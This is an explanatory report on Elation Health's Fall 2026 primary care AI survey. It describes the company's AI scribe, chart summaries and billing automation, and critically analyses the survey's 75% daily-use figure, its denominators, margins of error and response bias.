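# Elation Health's Fall 2026 Primary Care AI Survey

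## Who is Elation Health, and what AI tools do its customers use?

Elation Health is a San Francisco company that sells electronic health record (EHR) software to primary care practices in the United States, which use it to keep charts, write notes, place orders and often send bills. Elation has built a growing set of AI features into its EHR, and in December 2026 it released a survey of its users. In *Elation Health Fall 2026 Primary Care AI Survey*, Fred Pennic (2026) reports that 75% of the surveyed clinicians use AI every day. The meaning of that figure depends a good deal on who these clinicians are and what their software does for them.

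### Primary care and its paperwork

Primary care is the part of medicine that patients come to first and keep coming back to. Family physicians, general internists and pediatricians provide much of it in the United States, alongside nurse practitioners and physician assistants. All of them are called "primary care clinicians." Their work is broad, and one morning might include an ear infection, a blood pressure check and a patient with diabetes, depression and nine prescriptions. The clinician may follow all three patients for years.

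An independent practice is owned by its clinicians rather than by a hospital, an insurer or an investor. Many are small, and a small practice has no central billing department to handle its paperwork. Keith Perkins Jr., who owns an internal medicine and pediatrics practice and does its billing, said "I used to feel like I had two full-time jobs". The quotation comes from a product announcement, Elation Health's *Elation Announces AI‑Powered Fast Lane for Primary Care Billing* (2026), so Elation had a marketing reason to quote him, but the double role does exist in practices of that size.

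Most of the desk work starts with the visit note. Clinicians use the note to remember the patient, and it also serves as a legal record and the justification for the bill. Under fee-for-service, where insurers pay for each visit or procedure, a visit coded as more complex earns more, and the note has to support the code. The American Academy of Family Physicians estimates in *Medical billing and coding* that coding visits too low a few times a day loses an average of $30,000 a year. Between appointments, someone also has to read and answer an inbox of lab results, refill requests, specialists' letters and patient messages. There are also claims to prepare and refused ones to fix.

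Charting and messages that don't fit into clinic hours move to the evening, and this after-hours work is nicknamed "pajama time". Clinicians often mention it together with burnout, the work-related exhaustion and detachment that researchers measure with standard questionnaires. Heidi's *Clinicians Are Adopting AI to Solve the Documentation Crisis* (2026) surveyed 1,823 clinicians in 25 countries, and 88% named documentation as their most time-consuming task. Heidi sells an AI product for documentation, and its sample was not limited to American primary care, so the number is better as an illustration than as a measurement.

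### The company and its customers

Kyna Fong, Elation's co-founder and chief executive, once did the billing for a small primary care practice herself. In Fierce Healthcare's *Elation Health rolls out suite of native-built AI products, no cost added*, she described the company as a reaction to record systems "built around billing or administrative needs". (Much of what Elation launched in 2026 was nonetheless billing software.)

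In August, Elation Health (2026) reported having more than 50,000 clinical users and 24 million patients. It had reported 46,000 users the previous December (Elation Health, 2025). These are the company's own counts, and "clinical users" may include nurses and medical assistants as well as physicians.

Elation Health's typical customer is a small, independent practice. KLAS, a firm that rates health software, ranked Elation first in 2025 among record systems for independent practices of one to ten physicians. *Elation Survey Reveals 8 out of 10 Primary Care Physicians Are Concerned* (2026) describes the 280 Elation clinicians surveyed early that year as "predominantly independent" and reports that 70% had practiced for eleven years or more. Customers are paid in different ways, and Elation markets its scribe to new practices, practices that bill insurers, "value-based" practices whose pay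 depends partly on results, and direct primary care practices, whose patients pay a membership fee.

Elation has a direct interest in how often these people use AI. Its AI scribe, Note Assist, comes with ten free notes per clinician per month, an offer the company is still rolling out. A clinician who sees twenty patients a day would use up the allowance by midday on the first working day. The start button is then disabled until the next month, unless the clinician asks for an upgrade. Elation Health's *Note Assist Guide FAQ* says the free notes let customers try the tool "before considering higher volume usage". The unlimited version is tied to one clinician's account, so a practice that hires a new doctor has to request it again. The billing software is a separate subscription. Other AI features, including chart summaries, cost nothing extra, though they presumably help Elation win and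 keep customers.

### One visit through the software

Suppose a patient with diabetes comes in for a follow-up and mentions that her wrist hurts.

Before the patient arrives, the clinician opens her chart, which after ten years may hold hundreds of documents. To get a short summary, the clinician uses a feature called Clinical Insights, typing a topic or question into the chart's search box or pressing a preset button. A large language model (a program that writes text by predicting which words are likely to come next) writes the summary. Elation Health's *Using the search tool in your patient chart* explains that each statement has a numbered citation linked to the source record. The model is Claude, from the AI company Anthropic. Anthropic reports that the first version of Clinical Insights, launched in September 2025 on another provider's model, took a median of 26 seconds to show anything.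 Elation Health switched to Claude that November and announced a 61% cut, which would reduce the wait to about ten seconds.

Elation's current help pages describe what looks like the same tool under the name Elation AI. According to Elation Health's *Elation AI FAQ*, it reads only part of the chart, including the problem list, medications, allergies, the last ten structured lab reports and summaries of up to twenty recent signed visit notes. It can't read draft notes, confidential notes or images. The summary would therefore leave out a hospital letter that the practice scanned in as a picture, and the clinician might not find out, because answers "may be incomplete without flagging the gap". Nobody signs the summary, and although Elation tells clinicians to verify it against the full record, its instructions contain no step that makes them do so.

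In the exam room, the clinician asks the patient's permission to record and starts Note Assist. An AI scribe of this kind works in two stages. First, speech recognition transcribes the conversation on the screen as people talk. When the clinician ends the recording, a language model rewrites the transcript as a clinical note, using the practice's template and details from the chart. The model puts symptoms in the history, examination findings in the physical exam, and spoken blood pressure readings in the vital signs field. It leaves out unrelated conversation, such as talk about parking.

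The second stage separates a scribe from dictation software. Both can mishear a word, but a scribe can also leave out something that mattered, put it under the wrong heading, or write down something nobody said, because the model has to choose what belongs in the note. Elation Health says Note Assist can tell hypertension (high blood pressure) from hypotension (low blood pressure), and explains that the software uses context to make "accurate guesses". New material may replace conflicting text already in the draft.

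The clinician has to read the AI-written draft. Elation Health's *Note Assist Guide Using Note Assist* describes how AI-written text appears with a light orange highlight, which disappears once the clinician edits it. The clinician then signs the note as usual. The software erases the audio as soon as the transcript exists. Elation ordinarily keeps the transcript for 14 days after the clinician signs, so anyone who wants to compare the signed note with what people said in the room has to do it, or download a copy, within that time.

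Cleveland Clinic, a large hospital system, has a similar arrangement. It introduced another company's scribe in 2025, and more than 4,000 of its 6,000 eligible clinicians were using it within 15 weeks. Cleveland Clinic's *Less typing, more talking* sets out the same two conditions, that the clinician approves the text and the patient gives spoken consent. Fierce Healthcare's *Elation Health rolls out AI scribing tool embedded in its EHR* notes that most scribes are add-ons that a practice has to connect to its record system, while Elation built Note Assist into its own.

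While it records, Note Assist also lists what the clinician says she will do, such as order a blood test or a wrist X-ray, or make a referral. Elation Health's sales page, *A better AI-powered scribe*, describes this function, called Actions, as "drafting prescriptions, ordering labs, or sending referrals". But according to the company's user guide, clicking a lab, imaging or referral item opens a blank form, so the clinician still has to write the order. Only a message to the office staff comes with its text filled in.

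The software also helps with medication reconciliation, the routine comparison of the medicines on a patient's list with those the patient actually takes. It marks some entries as "likely not taking" and gives a reason for each. According to Elation Health's *Reconciling active medications*, the evidence used is how long the patient has had the drug, the pattern of pharmacy fills, the problem list and the patient's age. A person decides whether to discontinue a marked entry, and can discontinue several at once. Since March 2026 the software has merged identical medications automatically, according to Elation Health's *Product Updates March 2026* (2026), though users can undo a merge.

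### From the note to the payment

Note Assist writes the names of diagnoses but adds no billing codes. A separate feature, AI Coding, reads the note and the chart and adds codes to the bill for the visit, diagnoses, drugs and vaccines. The user can open a short rationale next to a suggested code, along with the passage of the note that supports it, and can restore the bill to its earlier state with one button. Staff as well as clinicians can run the tool, according to Elation Health's *AI Billing Guide Coding*, so the person who checks the codes may never have met the patient.

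The software then tests the bill for errors such as lapsed insurance or a missing drug code. Bills that pass go on to the billing program as claims, and some of them skip the list that a biller would normally work through. According to Elation Health's *AI Billing Guide auto queue claims*, a claim with a single charge skips the list if it passed every check, and a claim with several charges skips it if the software assigns a confidence score of 90% or more, based on the practice's history with similar claims. Users cannot see the score. Elation Health's *AI Billing Introduction* states that "Claims are never billed automatically", so a person has to open the queue, check that everything in it is ready to send, and click "Bill Now" twice.

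Elation Health reported that in its pilot practices, the software created 72% of eligible claims "touchlessly", and that people then reviewed, confirmed and submitted more than 95% of those with no further manual work. "Touchless" seems to mean that nobody had to correct the claim. A person still had to submit it, and the figures cannot show whether that person read the claim or only clicked.

The last step begins when the insurer pays and returns an electronic statement of what it allowed, what it refused and what the patient owes. Someone has to enter those amounts against the right claims, which billers call posting. Jasmine Pennic's *Elation Health Launches Automated Payment Posting* (2026) covered the October launch of a feature that is supposed to complete the process from signed note to posted payment with "zero manual billing intervention". Elation Health's *Viewing ERAs and auto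 posting*, which may predate the launch, describes more manual work. A user clicks a button to post a statement, confirms it and then reviews the result. A person has to handle refused claims and reversed payments. Even if the October version removes the first click, a practice would be unwise to drop the review, since Elation advises users to look for negative balances and zero payments.

### Built-in tools, search assistants and chatbots

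Everything in that visit happened inside the EHR, but a clinician can also use AI outside Elation's software. Medical search assistants answer clinical questions from published medical sources. One of them, UpToDate Expert AI, draws on a reference work that many physicians already consult. Its publisher, Wolters Kluwer (2026), reports that about 2,500 American hospitals and health systems have adopted it. General chatbots such as ChatGPT answer the same questions, but no medical publisher selects their sources. When a clinician uses either kind of tool in a separate window, it has only the patient information the clinician types in, and its answers reach the chart only if someone copies them there.

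Elation AI overlaps with search assistants. It also takes open-ended questions, and the company suggests it for tasks people use search assistants for, such as checking a drug interaction or thinking through a diagnosis. Users may also not notice some of the AI they rely on. For example, a biller whose claims skip the worklist because of a hidden confidence score might not mention that AI in a questionnaire.

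Surveys of physicians usually group much of this together. In the American Medical Association's *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* (2026), more than 80% of 1,692 physicians used AI professionally, for an average of 2.3 purposes, and nearly 40% used it to summarize research and standards of care. Vaidya (2026), in *Despite concerns, AI becomes daily fixture in physician workflows*, reported on another survey in which many physicians used AI to review the literature and make clinical decisions. None of those uses requires an AI scribe or an EHR with built-in AI. A clinician who asks a chatbot one dosing question every morning and one who starts every note from a Note Assist draft could both truthfully say they use AI daily.

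## What did the survey ask, and what did it find?

Elation surveyed its own users between September 23 and October 2, 2026, according to Pennic, who covered the results for the trade site HIT Consultant on December 1. Pennic noted that the charts in Elation's report run to October 6, but the four-day difference probably doesn't matter. Of the 218 people who responded, the main results describe the 142 who use AI: 120 clinicians, 18 administrators and 4 billers.

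The table gives the results for clinicians, with administrators and billers beside them where Pennic reports a separate figure.

| Answer | Clinicians | Administrators and billers |
|---|---|---|
| Use AI every day | 75% | 64% |
| Use AI at least weekly | 92% | 82% |
| AI saves time | 64% | 68% |
| AI reduces stress or burnout | 48% | 32% |
| More engaged with patients during visits | 46% | – |
| Less cognitive burden | 42% | – |
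| More joy in work | 29% | – |
| Top goal for saved time: more time with patients | 37% | – |
| Top goal: less after-hours work | 32% | 41% |
| Top goal: more complex patient needs | 12% | – |
| Top goal: more proactive or preventive care | 12% | – |
| Top goal: seeing more patients | 1% | – |
| AI will probably or definitely become necessary | 75% | – |
| AI should assist, with clinicians in charge | 91% | – |
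| Builds confidence: clinician has the final decision | 53% | – |
| Builds confidence: clinical development and validation | 43% | – |
| Builds confidence: built into the EHR | 36% | – |
| Decides adoption: accuracy and reliability | 45% | – |
| Decides adoption: clinician control | 18% | – |
| Decides adoption: speed and efficiency | 15% | – |
| Barrier: cost | 20% | 23% |
| Barrier: trust or accuracy | 19% | – |
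| Barrier: time to learn or adjust | 12% | – |
| High concern about accuracy and liability | 67% | 73% |
| High concern about privacy, security and compliance | 56% | 77% |

The right-hand column covers 22 people, so one person changes a figure by four or five percentage points. For example, administrators and billers look slightly more likely than clinicians to save time with AI, a gap that one person accounts for. Pennic attributes the column's last two figures, 73% and 77%, to administrators alone. That can't be right if all 18 administrators answered, because no whole number out of 18 gives either percentage. The figures match 16 and 17 out of 22.

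### How often people use AI, and what they get from it

Three quarters of the clinicians use AI every day, up from 45% in May 2025, although the newer survey covered more categories of AI. Another 17% use it weekly, and the remaining 8%, or about ten clinicians, use it less often.

The questions about benefits seem to have been narrower than those about daily use. Pennic reports the answers about benefits as applying to "Elation's AI-powered platform", but doesn't limit the daily use figures in this way. Respondents who use a chatbot daily but don't use Note Assist would presumably count toward the 75%, and might have no benefit from Elation's tools to report.

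Clinicians could evidently choose several benefits, because the five percentages add up to 229%. The most common was saving time, which 64% of these AI users reported. If all 120 clinicians answered both questions, 90 use AI every day and 77 reported that it saves them time, so at least 13 use it daily without reporting that benefit.

They may have other reasons to keep using a scribe. Nearly half of the clinicians felt more engaged with patients during visits, which is plausible if they no longer type while the patient talks. Forty-two percent reported less cognitive burden, the mental effort of holding many things in mind at once. A scribe could help with either without shortening the day, particularly if the clinician uses the time saved to correct the draft.

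Forty-eight percent said AI reduces their stress or burnout, down from 61% of clinicians in Elation Health's *Elation Survey* (2025). In the 2025 survey, 61% also reported "significant" time savings, which the company put at more than two hours a day. The share who save time has hardly changed since then. The drop in reported relief doesn't necessarily mean the software has become less helpful for stress, since Elation may have worded the questions or chosen the respondents differently. Both years' figures are also clinicians' opinions about what AI has done, not results from a standard burnout questionnaire, so a clinician who reported less burnout could still score as burned out.

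### What clinicians want the time for

Elation also asked clinicians for the most important way they want AI to give them time back. More time with patients came first and less after-hours work second. Pennic adds the two together to get the 69% who want time back within their existing way of working. Only 1%, or one of the 120 clinicians, chose seeing more patients.

Respondents could give only one answer, so the 1% is a weaker finding than it looks. A clinician who most wants to get home on time might also want to fit in two more appointments a week, but could not report both. The ranking is still a problem for anyone who expects AI to pay for itself through higher patient volume. Under fee-for-service, an evening free of charting earns nothing, and a longer visit with the same patient earns more only if it supports a higher billing code.

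Administrators and billers were more likely than other respondents to want less after-hours work, and nine of the 22 put it first. Two of them seem to have chosen more patients, since Pennic reports that 2% of all 142 respondents did, or about three people.

All of these answers are about what people would like. *Primary Care Doctors Daily AI Usage Hits 75 Percent* (Yesil, 2026) presents them as a description of behavior, with clinicians already using AI as "a buffer against clinical exhaustion". Elation's question can't support that, because a practice owner with a loan to repay might sincerely prefer longer visits and still fill the free half hour with another patient.

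### The forecast in the headline

The second 75% in the survey's headline is the share of clinicians who said that AI will "probably or definitely" become necessary for the financial and operational sustainability of primary care practices. The share is the same among all 142 respondents, so 16 or 17 of the 22 administrators and billers must have agreed.

This forecast is imprecise. It combines people who are certain with people who only think it likely, and Pennic does not say how many there were of each. He also gives no date by which AI is supposed to become necessary. The question covers both finances and operations, so a clinician who thinks a practice could stay solvent without AI, but could never keep up with its inbox, might well have answered yes.

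Coverage of the survey soon dropped the future tense. Yesil mentioned that the data are self-reported, but wrote on December 2 that "EHR automation is now essential for practice sustainability". Pennic's headline, "75% Use AI Daily and See It as Necessary for Practice Sustainability", also uses the present tense, and it reads as though the same group of clinicians gave both answers.

The two results are separate, and simple arithmetic limits how far they can overlap. Of the 120 clinicians, 90 use AI every day and 30 do not. Another count of 90 expects AI to become necessary. Suppose that all 30 of the less frequent users are among the people who expect this. The remaining 60 who expect it would then have to be daily users, because nobody else is left. So at least 60 clinicians, or half, fit the headline's description, and at most 90 do. In percentages:

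75% + 75% − 100% = 50%

This assumes that the same people answered both questions. If their answers were unrelated, about 56% of clinicians (0.75 × 0.75) would be in both groups. The real share is probably higher, since people who rely on a tool every day have more reason to think practices will need it. But Pennic reports only the two totals, so we can't tell the exact share.

### Control and accuracy

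In the survey, 91% of clinicians and 89% of all respondents said AI should assist while clinicians stay in charge of decisions. Few clinicians would probably disagree, because the question was whether they should keep their own authority, and agreeing didn't commit them to any specific practice, such as reading every draft to the end.

Elation's more specific questions are more informative. When asked what gives them the most confidence in an AI tool, 53% of clinicians chose having the final decision, 43% chose clinical development and validation, and 36% chose having the tool built into the EHR. These add up to more than 100%, so clinicians could again pick more than one answer. "Clinical development and validation" means roughly that people with clinical knowledge built the tool and that someone checked that it works. The EHR answer is convenient for Elation, which sells AI built into an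 EHR to people who had already chosen that EHR.

Elation then asked clinicians to choose the one factor that would decide whether they adopt a tool, and the order changed. Accuracy and reliability came first with 45%, and clinician control fell to 18%. The two results can both be true. If every tool a clinician would consider lets her edit and sign the note, she would choose between them on accuracy rather than control. Accuracy may also make control more practical, because a clinician has to check an unreliable draft line by line to stay in charge of it, which uses up the time the tool was supposed to save.

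Accuracy had a bigger lead in Elation's 2025 survey of 291 customers. In that survey, 59% said accuracy and reliability mattered most when choosing an AI tool, and 22% said fit with their workflow, according to Elation Health's *Nearly 40% of Primary Care Clinicians Now Use AI Daily*. Clinicians may care less about accuracy now because the tools have improved. Or Elation may have offered a different list of answers, in which case the drop from 59% to 45% is weak evidence that clinicians' priorities changed.

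### Barriers and worries

Clinicians named cost as a barrier most often, at 20%, even though several of Elation's AI features cost nothing extra. Trust or accuracy came second at 19%, a difference of about one person, and the time needed to learn or adjust to a tool came third. The three add up to 51%, so if each clinician gave one answer, about half named another barrier or none.

Pennic describes these as practical hurdles "rather than ideological resistance". They are practical, but the survey was unlikely to find much ideological resistance because the 142 people behind these figures all use AI, which excludes physicians who avoid it on principle.

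Elation also asked people to rate their concerns from one to five, and Pennic counts a four or five as high concern. By that measure, 67% of clinicians are highly concerned about accuracy and liability, but only 19% called trust or accuracy a barrier to using AI. Both can be true because these clinicians use AI despite their concerns. They can worry a great deal about a wrong dose in a draft note and still use the AI scribe, as long as they think they will catch the mistake.

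The rating also combines the worry that the software will be wrong with the worry that the clinician will be legally responsible when it is. A clinician who finds Note Assist very accurate but is very worried about malpractice suits would answer five, and so would one who has caught it inventing symptoms. Better software would help the second clinician more than the first, who needs a clearer rule about who is at fault.

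Privacy, security and compliance worried 56% of clinicians and 77% of administrators and billers (17 of 22). The gap is uncertain with so few people, but it would make sense in a small practice, where the office manager often signs the vendor's contract and would have to deal with a data breach.

Physicians outside Elation's customer base share these worries. When the American Medical Association asked physicians early in 2026 what would help them adopt AI, 88% rated proof of safety and effectiveness as important, and 86% said the same of assurances about data privacy. The association also lists clear rules on liability for errors as something that would help. Its percentages are higher than most of Elation's, partly because physicians could rate everything on the list as important. In the same survey, 40% of physicians were equally excited and concerned about AI, as many of Elation's clinicians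 seem to be.

### Federal rules

On federal oversight, 38% of those surveyed wanted clear guardrails that still allow innovation, and 20% wanted comprehensive standards, so a 58% majority favored federal rules of some sort. The more popular answer is also easier to agree with, because it combines safety and progress, and respondents could choose it without saying which rules they would accept. Meanwhile, 63% reported no change so far from federal AI policy.

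There may not have been much policy for them to notice. The US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) was still seeking advice in December 2025, when it issued a request for information on how it could speed up the use of AI in clinical care, as AuntMinnie's *MGMA urges HHS to establish guardrails for AI adoption* reports. The request contained ten questions, including one about the biggest barriers to adoption. The SBA Office of Advocacy (2026), which represents small businesses inside the federal government, held a roundtable on these questions in January with more than seventy participants and sent HHS a summary of their views.

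The Medical Group Management Association, whose members run medical practices, also sent comments, asking for clear standards and dependable payment. The request for payment fits with cost being the most common barrier in Elation's survey. The association also wanted federal policy to ensure that clinicians can review what AI tools produce, without adding to their administrative burden. Those two goals are in tension because reviewing a draft is itself administrative work.

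## Whom does the 75% describe?

The 75% figure comes from 120 clinicians, 90 of whom use AI every day. All 120 use Elation's record system, chose to answer the company's questionnaire, and already used AI when they did. Retellings can easily omit these conditions. Yesil, for example, writes that "Daily AI adoption among primary care clinicians surged" to 75%, as though Elation had surveyed the whole profession.

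### From 218 responses to 120 clinicians

Pennic describes the respondents as "live Elation users", which presumably means their practices were already using the software. He gives their roles and those of the AI users whose answers make up the main results.

| Role | Responded | In the AI-using group | Outside it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinicians | 163 | 120 | 43 |
| Administrative or operations staff | 43 | 18 | 25 |
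| Billers | 12 | 4 | 8 |
| Total | 218 | 142 | 76 |

The number 43 appears twice by coincidence, once for the office staff who responded and once for the clinicians outside the AI-using group.

Pennic doesn't state the base of the daily-use figure, but his other numbers make it fairly clear. He reports that 92% of clinicians and 82% of administrators and billers use AI at least weekly. If these were percentages of the 179 people who finished the questionnaire, at least 147 people would use AI every week, but the AI-using group has only 142 people. If they were percentages of all 218 who started it, 150 clinicians and 45 others would use AI weekly, which is 53 more people than the group contains. Only 39 people failed to finish, so dropouts can't explain the difference. Unless Elation excluded some AI users for a reason Pennic doesn't mention, the 75% has to be a share of clinicians who use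 AI.

The 179 people who finished are 82% of those who responded. This completion rate is easy to mistake for a response rate, which is the share of invited people who take part, but the two can be very different. In *Perceptions and attitudes toward artificial intelligence among frontline physicians and physicians’ assistants*, a survey in Kansas, 532 of the 12,290 clinicians on the state medical board's email list responded (4.3%). Of the 519 who agreed to take part, 76% finished. Among the 125 who didn't, 50 answered no questions and 75 stopped after two. If Elation's 39 dropouts stopped that early, some of them may never have told the company whether they use AI.

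Dropouts can't account for everyone outside the AI-using group, though. The survey had 179 finishers and the group had only 142 members, so at least 37 people finished but weren't in the group, presumably because they don't use AI. At most 33 of them were administrators or billers, so at least four clinicians seem to have completed the questionnaire as non-users, and there may have been many more.

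### Adding back the other 43 clinicians

The share of all 163 responding clinicians who are daily users depends on 43 people about whom Pennic reports nothing else. The table shows how the 75% changes under three assumptions about them.

| Assumption | Daily users | Clinicians counted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| None of the 43 uses AI daily | 90 | 163 | 55% |
| Clinicians finished at the overall rate of 82%, all 120 AI users finished, and dropouts don't count | 90 | 134 | 67% |
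| The 43 use AI daily as often as the 120 do | 122 | 163 | 75% |

The 67% assumes that 82% of the 163 clinicians, or 134 people, finished the survey. Of these, 120 use AI. The other 14 don't, but they belong in the base because they finished. The weak point is the assumption that clinicians were as likely to finish as office staff, which nobody outside Elation can check.

Neither end of the range is very likely. The figure would be 55% only if none of the 43 clinicians who dropped out use AI daily. For it to be 75%, those 43 would have to be typical AI users, but at least four of them apparently don't use AI, and allowing for those four lowers the top of the range to about 73%. A figure in the sixties seems the best guess.

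The choice of base can change a percentage substantially, as another survey shows. *Trusted but Not Fully Verified* surveyed 126 healthcare professionals about their use of generative AI for clinical documentation. Fifty-six used it regularly, 23 occasionally and 47 never. The paper reported regular use of 44%, based on all 126 respondents. Excluding the 47 who had never used it would have raised the figure to 71% (56 of 79).

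A sponsor can also exclude non-users by inviting only users to take the survey. Vanderbilt University Medical Center, a large health system in Tennessee, gave more than 2,400 clinicians access to an AI scribe in January 2025. Wright, Nall and colleagues (2025), in *Enterprise-wide simultaneous deployment of ambient scribe technology*, report that 91% of survey respondents would be disappointed to lose it. Vanderbilt sent the survey to 947 people who had used the scribe, and 209 replied, so the 91% amounts to 190 clinicians. About half of those with access had not tried the scribe by the end of March. Some had Android phones, which it didn't support, some didn't know they had access, and others were happy with the way they already worked. The 91% doesn't include their opinions, as Wright and colleagues acknowledge.

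### The margin of error

Even if the 120 clinicians were a perfect miniature of some larger group, chance would make the 75% imprecise. The usual formula for a 95% margin of error is

margin = 1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n)

where p is the share who gave an answer and n is the number of people in the base. For the clinicians, p is 0.75 and n is 120:

1.96 × √(0.75 × 0.25 / 120) = 0.077

The 75% has a margin of error of about 8 percentage points, which gives a range from 67% to 83%. For the 22 administrators and billers, 64% of whom use AI daily, the margin is 20 points, which gives a range from 44% to 84%. The ranges overlap so much that we can't tell from the survey whether daily AI use is really more common among clinicians than among their office staff.

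The formula assumes a random sample. If Elation drew 120 names at random from all its AI-using clinicians, got an answer from each person, and repeated this many times, about 95% of the samples would produce a share within 8 points of the true one. But Elation's respondents volunteered, and the formula doesn't account for the bias that can introduce.

*Ambient AI in primary care* (Blease, Kharko and colleagues, 2026) has the same difficulty with its survey of 1,003 British general practitioners (GPs). It gives confidence intervals but explains that, without a random sample, these describe the precision of the sample's own figures and not the share of all GPs. A random sample doesn't entirely solve the problem either, because people can still decline to respond. In *The impact of survey mode on the response rate* (Weaver, Beebe and Rockwood, 2019), 18.6% of a random sample of Minnesota's licensed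 physicians responded.

A small difference in willingness to answer can have a large effect. Suppose that 1,000 clinicians use AI, 600 of them daily and 400 less often, and that 15% of the daily users and 7.5% of the others answer a survey. The respondents would be 90 daily users and 30 others, the same numbers as in Elation's results. The reported share of daily users would be 75%, when the true share is 60%, which is outside the margin of error. A survey ten times as large would have a margin of about 2.5 points, but the reported share would still be 75%.

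Nobody knows whether daily users were twice as likely as other clinicians to answer Elation's survey. If they were, and the low figure of 55% were the right starting point, about 38% of all Elation's clinicians would be daily users. If the heaviest users were too busy to respond, the share among all clinicians would instead be higher than the share among respondents.

### Who answers a survey about AI

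Elation's customers already differ from other primary care clinicians before they are invited to the survey. They can try several AI features without buying anything, which should make daily use more common among them. But the size of their practices may make it less common. In Elation's early 2026 survey, 52% of the clinicians had no affiliation with a health system, and small independent practices often have nobody whose job is to set up new software. In Britain, Blease and colleagues found that GPs in the smallest practices made up 12% of those who didn't use AI scribes but only 4% of those who did. It isn't clear which effect is stronger.

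Then there is the invitation. Pennic doesn't report how many people Elation invited or how it reached them. If it wrote to all of its 50,000 or so clinical users, about one in 300 answered as a clinician. If it wrote to 1,000 clinicians, about one in six did. These would be very different surveys, and the published percentages would look the same. Blease and colleagues, by comparison, reported that they emailed 2,855 GPs, that 1,776 opened the message, 676 clicked the link and 601 finished, for a response rate of 21%. (They also recruited 402 GPs through an advertisement on a website for doctors, and had no way to calculate a rate for those.)

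The wording and placement of an invitation can also affect who accepts it. *Assessing self-selection biases in Facebook-recruited online surveys* draws on a theory that people decide whether to take part based on what they would gain, including the chance to contribute on a subject that interests them, and on how prominently the invitation shows that benefit. If the theory is right, an email headed "Tell us how you use AI" would attract people who have something to say about their use of AI. A notice inside Elation's software would mostly reach people who log in often.

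There is some evidence that doctors behave this way. For *The use of opioids at the end of life*, Dutch researchers offered a much shorter form to physicians who didn't want to fill in the full questionnaire. Of the 406 who completed the full version, 99% had prescribed opioids in the past year, compared with 85% of the 78 who returned only the short form. Specialty may explain some of that gap, because hospital specialists were more likely to choose the short form. *Case management training needs to support vocational rehabilitation for case managers* cites several studies in which GPs who ignored surveys tended to be older and less interested in the subject, and more often worked in single-doctor practices. Many of Elation's customers are small practices, so the difference in practice size could matter.

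The most detailed evidence comes from a Stanford study, *Electronic Health Record Use Patterns Among Well-Being Survey Responders and Nonresponders* (Tawfik, Shanafelt and colleagues, 2025), which used EHR logs to compare responders and non-responders among 477 primary care physicians sent well-being surveys in 2019 and 2020. Physicians who always responded and physicians who never did had the same median age, 50, and about the same proportion of women. But in the month before the survey, the typical responder had about 120 appointments and the typical non-responder about 35. Responders also scored 7.0 on the software company's measure of EHR proficiency, compared with 3.1 for non-responders.

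Both differences would probably raise Elation's figure. A clinician who has mastered the record system is more likely to have tried its AI features, and one who sees patients only two days a week has little reason to use a scribe every day. However, the Stanford survey wasn't about AI, and its response rate was unusually high, at 80%. Payments to departments helped raise it, as did annual bonuses at the community clinics that depended on taking part. Elation's volunteers may differ from the rest of its customers in other ways.

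Tawfik and colleagues note that earlier studies had mostly found no meaningful differences between physicians who answer well-being surveys and those who don't. Many of those studies had only basic demographics to compare. *A method for achieving high response rates in national surveys*, which covers several surveys of American primary care physicians, is typical. Men made up 60% of those who never responded and 51% of those who responded at least once, and the age differences were small. Evidence that Elation's respondents matched its customers in age and sex would be useful, but it wouldn't rule out other differences, since the Stanford physicians matched in age and sex too.

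Nobody can measure this kind of bias in most volunteer surveys because, as *Differences between doctors of medicine and dental medicine* points out, there is generally no information about the people who chose not to answer. Elation, however, runs the software that all of its customers use, so it could compare how often respondents and non-respondents open Note Assist.

### A vendor questioning its own customers

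Research on sponsorship gives only limited support for distrusting a survey in which a company asks its customers about the kind of product it sells, mainly because it has tested something else. *Methods to increase response to postal and electronic questionnaires*, a review of trials, found two trials, with 3,845 participants, that tested whether university sponsorship affects response to an online questionnaire. The odds of responding were 16% lower with a university sponsor, but the result was also consistent with no effect. The trials measured how many people answered, and a software company's customers might answer at the usual rate but more favorably than usual.

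Survey researchers call this courtesy bias. According to *Scanning for satisfaction or digging for dismay*, respondents tend to play down problems and negative feelings, partly to please whoever is asking, and they overstate how closely they follow professional guidelines. A question about daily use leaves less room for politeness than one about whether the software has made work more joyful, but a clinician who used a scribe on four of her last five working days might still reasonably tick "every day", particularly if she likes the company.

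The sponsor also decides which results to publish. Late in 2025, Elation Health announced that 67% of clinicians had experienced more joy in their work "in select surveys", which left open what its other surveys had found. Elation did publish the much lower fall 2026 figure of 29%, so it doesn't publish only flattering results.

Elation also deserves some credit for publishing its counts. Readers can calculate the 55% and 67% in this section only because the published results include the number of responses, the number of completions and the size of the AI-using group, broken down by role. However, Pennic doesn't explain how Elation treated people who stopped halfway. The American Medical Association, by contrast, states that its 2026 survey counts some partial responses and that each percentage refers to the people who answered that question.

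It also makes sense to limit most of the questions to people who use AI, because a clinician who has never opened Note Assist can't know whether it saves her time. But this leaves out people who tried a tool and gave it up, or never wanted it. *Impact of Ambient Scribes on Primary Care Communication Pathways*, which recruited physicians with experience of AI scribes, acknowledges "inherently filtering out physicians who have rejected ambient scribes from the outset". Its researchers had the impression, though, that satisfied and less satisfied users ran into the same constraints. If that is true of Elation's customers, the 120 clinicians can tell the company a good deal about where its software falls short.

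Daily use is different, because a clinician who never uses AI can answer "never" when asked how often they use it. Elation must have asked a similar question to separate users from non-users, so it could probably publish the share of all respondents who use AI daily without running another survey.

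## Did daily use rise from 45% to 75%?

Daily AI use among Elation's clinicians has very probably grown since the spring of 2025, but perhaps by much less than 30 points. Pennic describes the 75% as "up directionally from 45% in May 2025" and cautions that the newer survey covered more categories of AI. The two percentages may also have different denominators. In July 2025, Elation published a different figure for daily use, 39.3%.

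### The earlier surveys

Elation has surveyed its customers about AI at least nine times since late 2023. The table lists the seven surveys for which Elation disclosed the number of respondents, along with each survey's closest measure of daily use.

| Survey | Respondents | Closest result to daily use |
|---|---|---|
| December 2023 | 229 clinicians | 33% were trying an AI scribe |
| 2024 | 156 clinicians | None |
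| September 2024 | 100 clinicians | None |
| May 2025 (probable date) | 291 clinicians | 39.3% or 45% used AI daily |
| November 2025 | 69 physicians | None |
| January–February 2026 | 280 clinicians | Just over 65% used AI at all |
| September–October 2026 | 163 clinicians, 120 of them in the AI-using group | 75% of the 120 used AI daily |

The first survey, Elation Health's *1 in 3 Primary Care Physicians Have Already Tried AI Scribe Tools*, covered only scribes. The next, Elation Health's *70% of Clinicians Agree on AI’s Promise to Increase Efficiencies*, mostly covered what clinicians hoped AI would do. For example, 67% thought AI had the promise to reduce stress and burnout, which they could believe without having used it.

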